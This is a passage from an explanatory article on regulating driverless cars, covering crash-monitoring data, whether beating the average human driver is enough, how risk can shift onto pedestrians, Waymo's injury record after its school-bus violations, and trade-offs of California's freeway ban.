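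Monitoring could catch some problems before anyone gets hurt. The European Commission presented research on driving data that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. A measure of following distance distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the data came from human drivers, and following distance wouldn't reveal that a car had failed to recognize a school bus.

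### Is safer than average safe enough?

The EU's 2022 regulation defines risk as unreasonable if it is higher overall than that of a human-driven vehicle in comparable service, although manufacturers must also consider data on careful drivers. Koopman argues that being safer than human drivers on average doesn't excuse a clear failure in one situation, such as passing a stopped school bus.

His other objection is that an average can hide a shift of risk from one group to another. Suppose human drivers in a city injure 80 people in cars and 20 pedestrians a year. If driverless cars injured 20 people in cars and 30 pedestrians, total injuries would fall by half, but pedestrians would be worse off. The EU regulation forbids cars from prioritizing the lives of people inside over those of people outside, but such a shift could happen even if every car followed that rule.

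Waymo's injury record doesn't show this pattern. Its cars do much better than its human benchmark with both pedestrians and cyclists, though the insurance institute has too little data on cyclists to confirm the result for them. "Pedestrians" and "cyclists" are also categories too broad to reveal a new risk to children boarding buses or to road crews at night.

Waymo responded to the school-bus dispute by citing its low rate of pedestrian injuries. The broader argument behind this response is serious, because keeping safer cars off the road also hurts people. Waymo's benchmark implies about 840 fewer injury crashes over 271.3 million miles. A comparison with the insurance institute's rates is less favorable to Waymo but still implies about 200 fewer in four cities.

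This is a good argument against banning the cars until they make no mistakes, but a weak one against fixing a mistake they repeat or keeping them out of the situations where they make it. A regulator can require a low overall crash rate, check the rate for each group of road users and restrict the kind of driving that leads to repeated violations. The restriction may create other risks. California's freeway ban protects construction crews, but it also moves some of Waymo's trips onto city streets, which generally have more crashes per mile.
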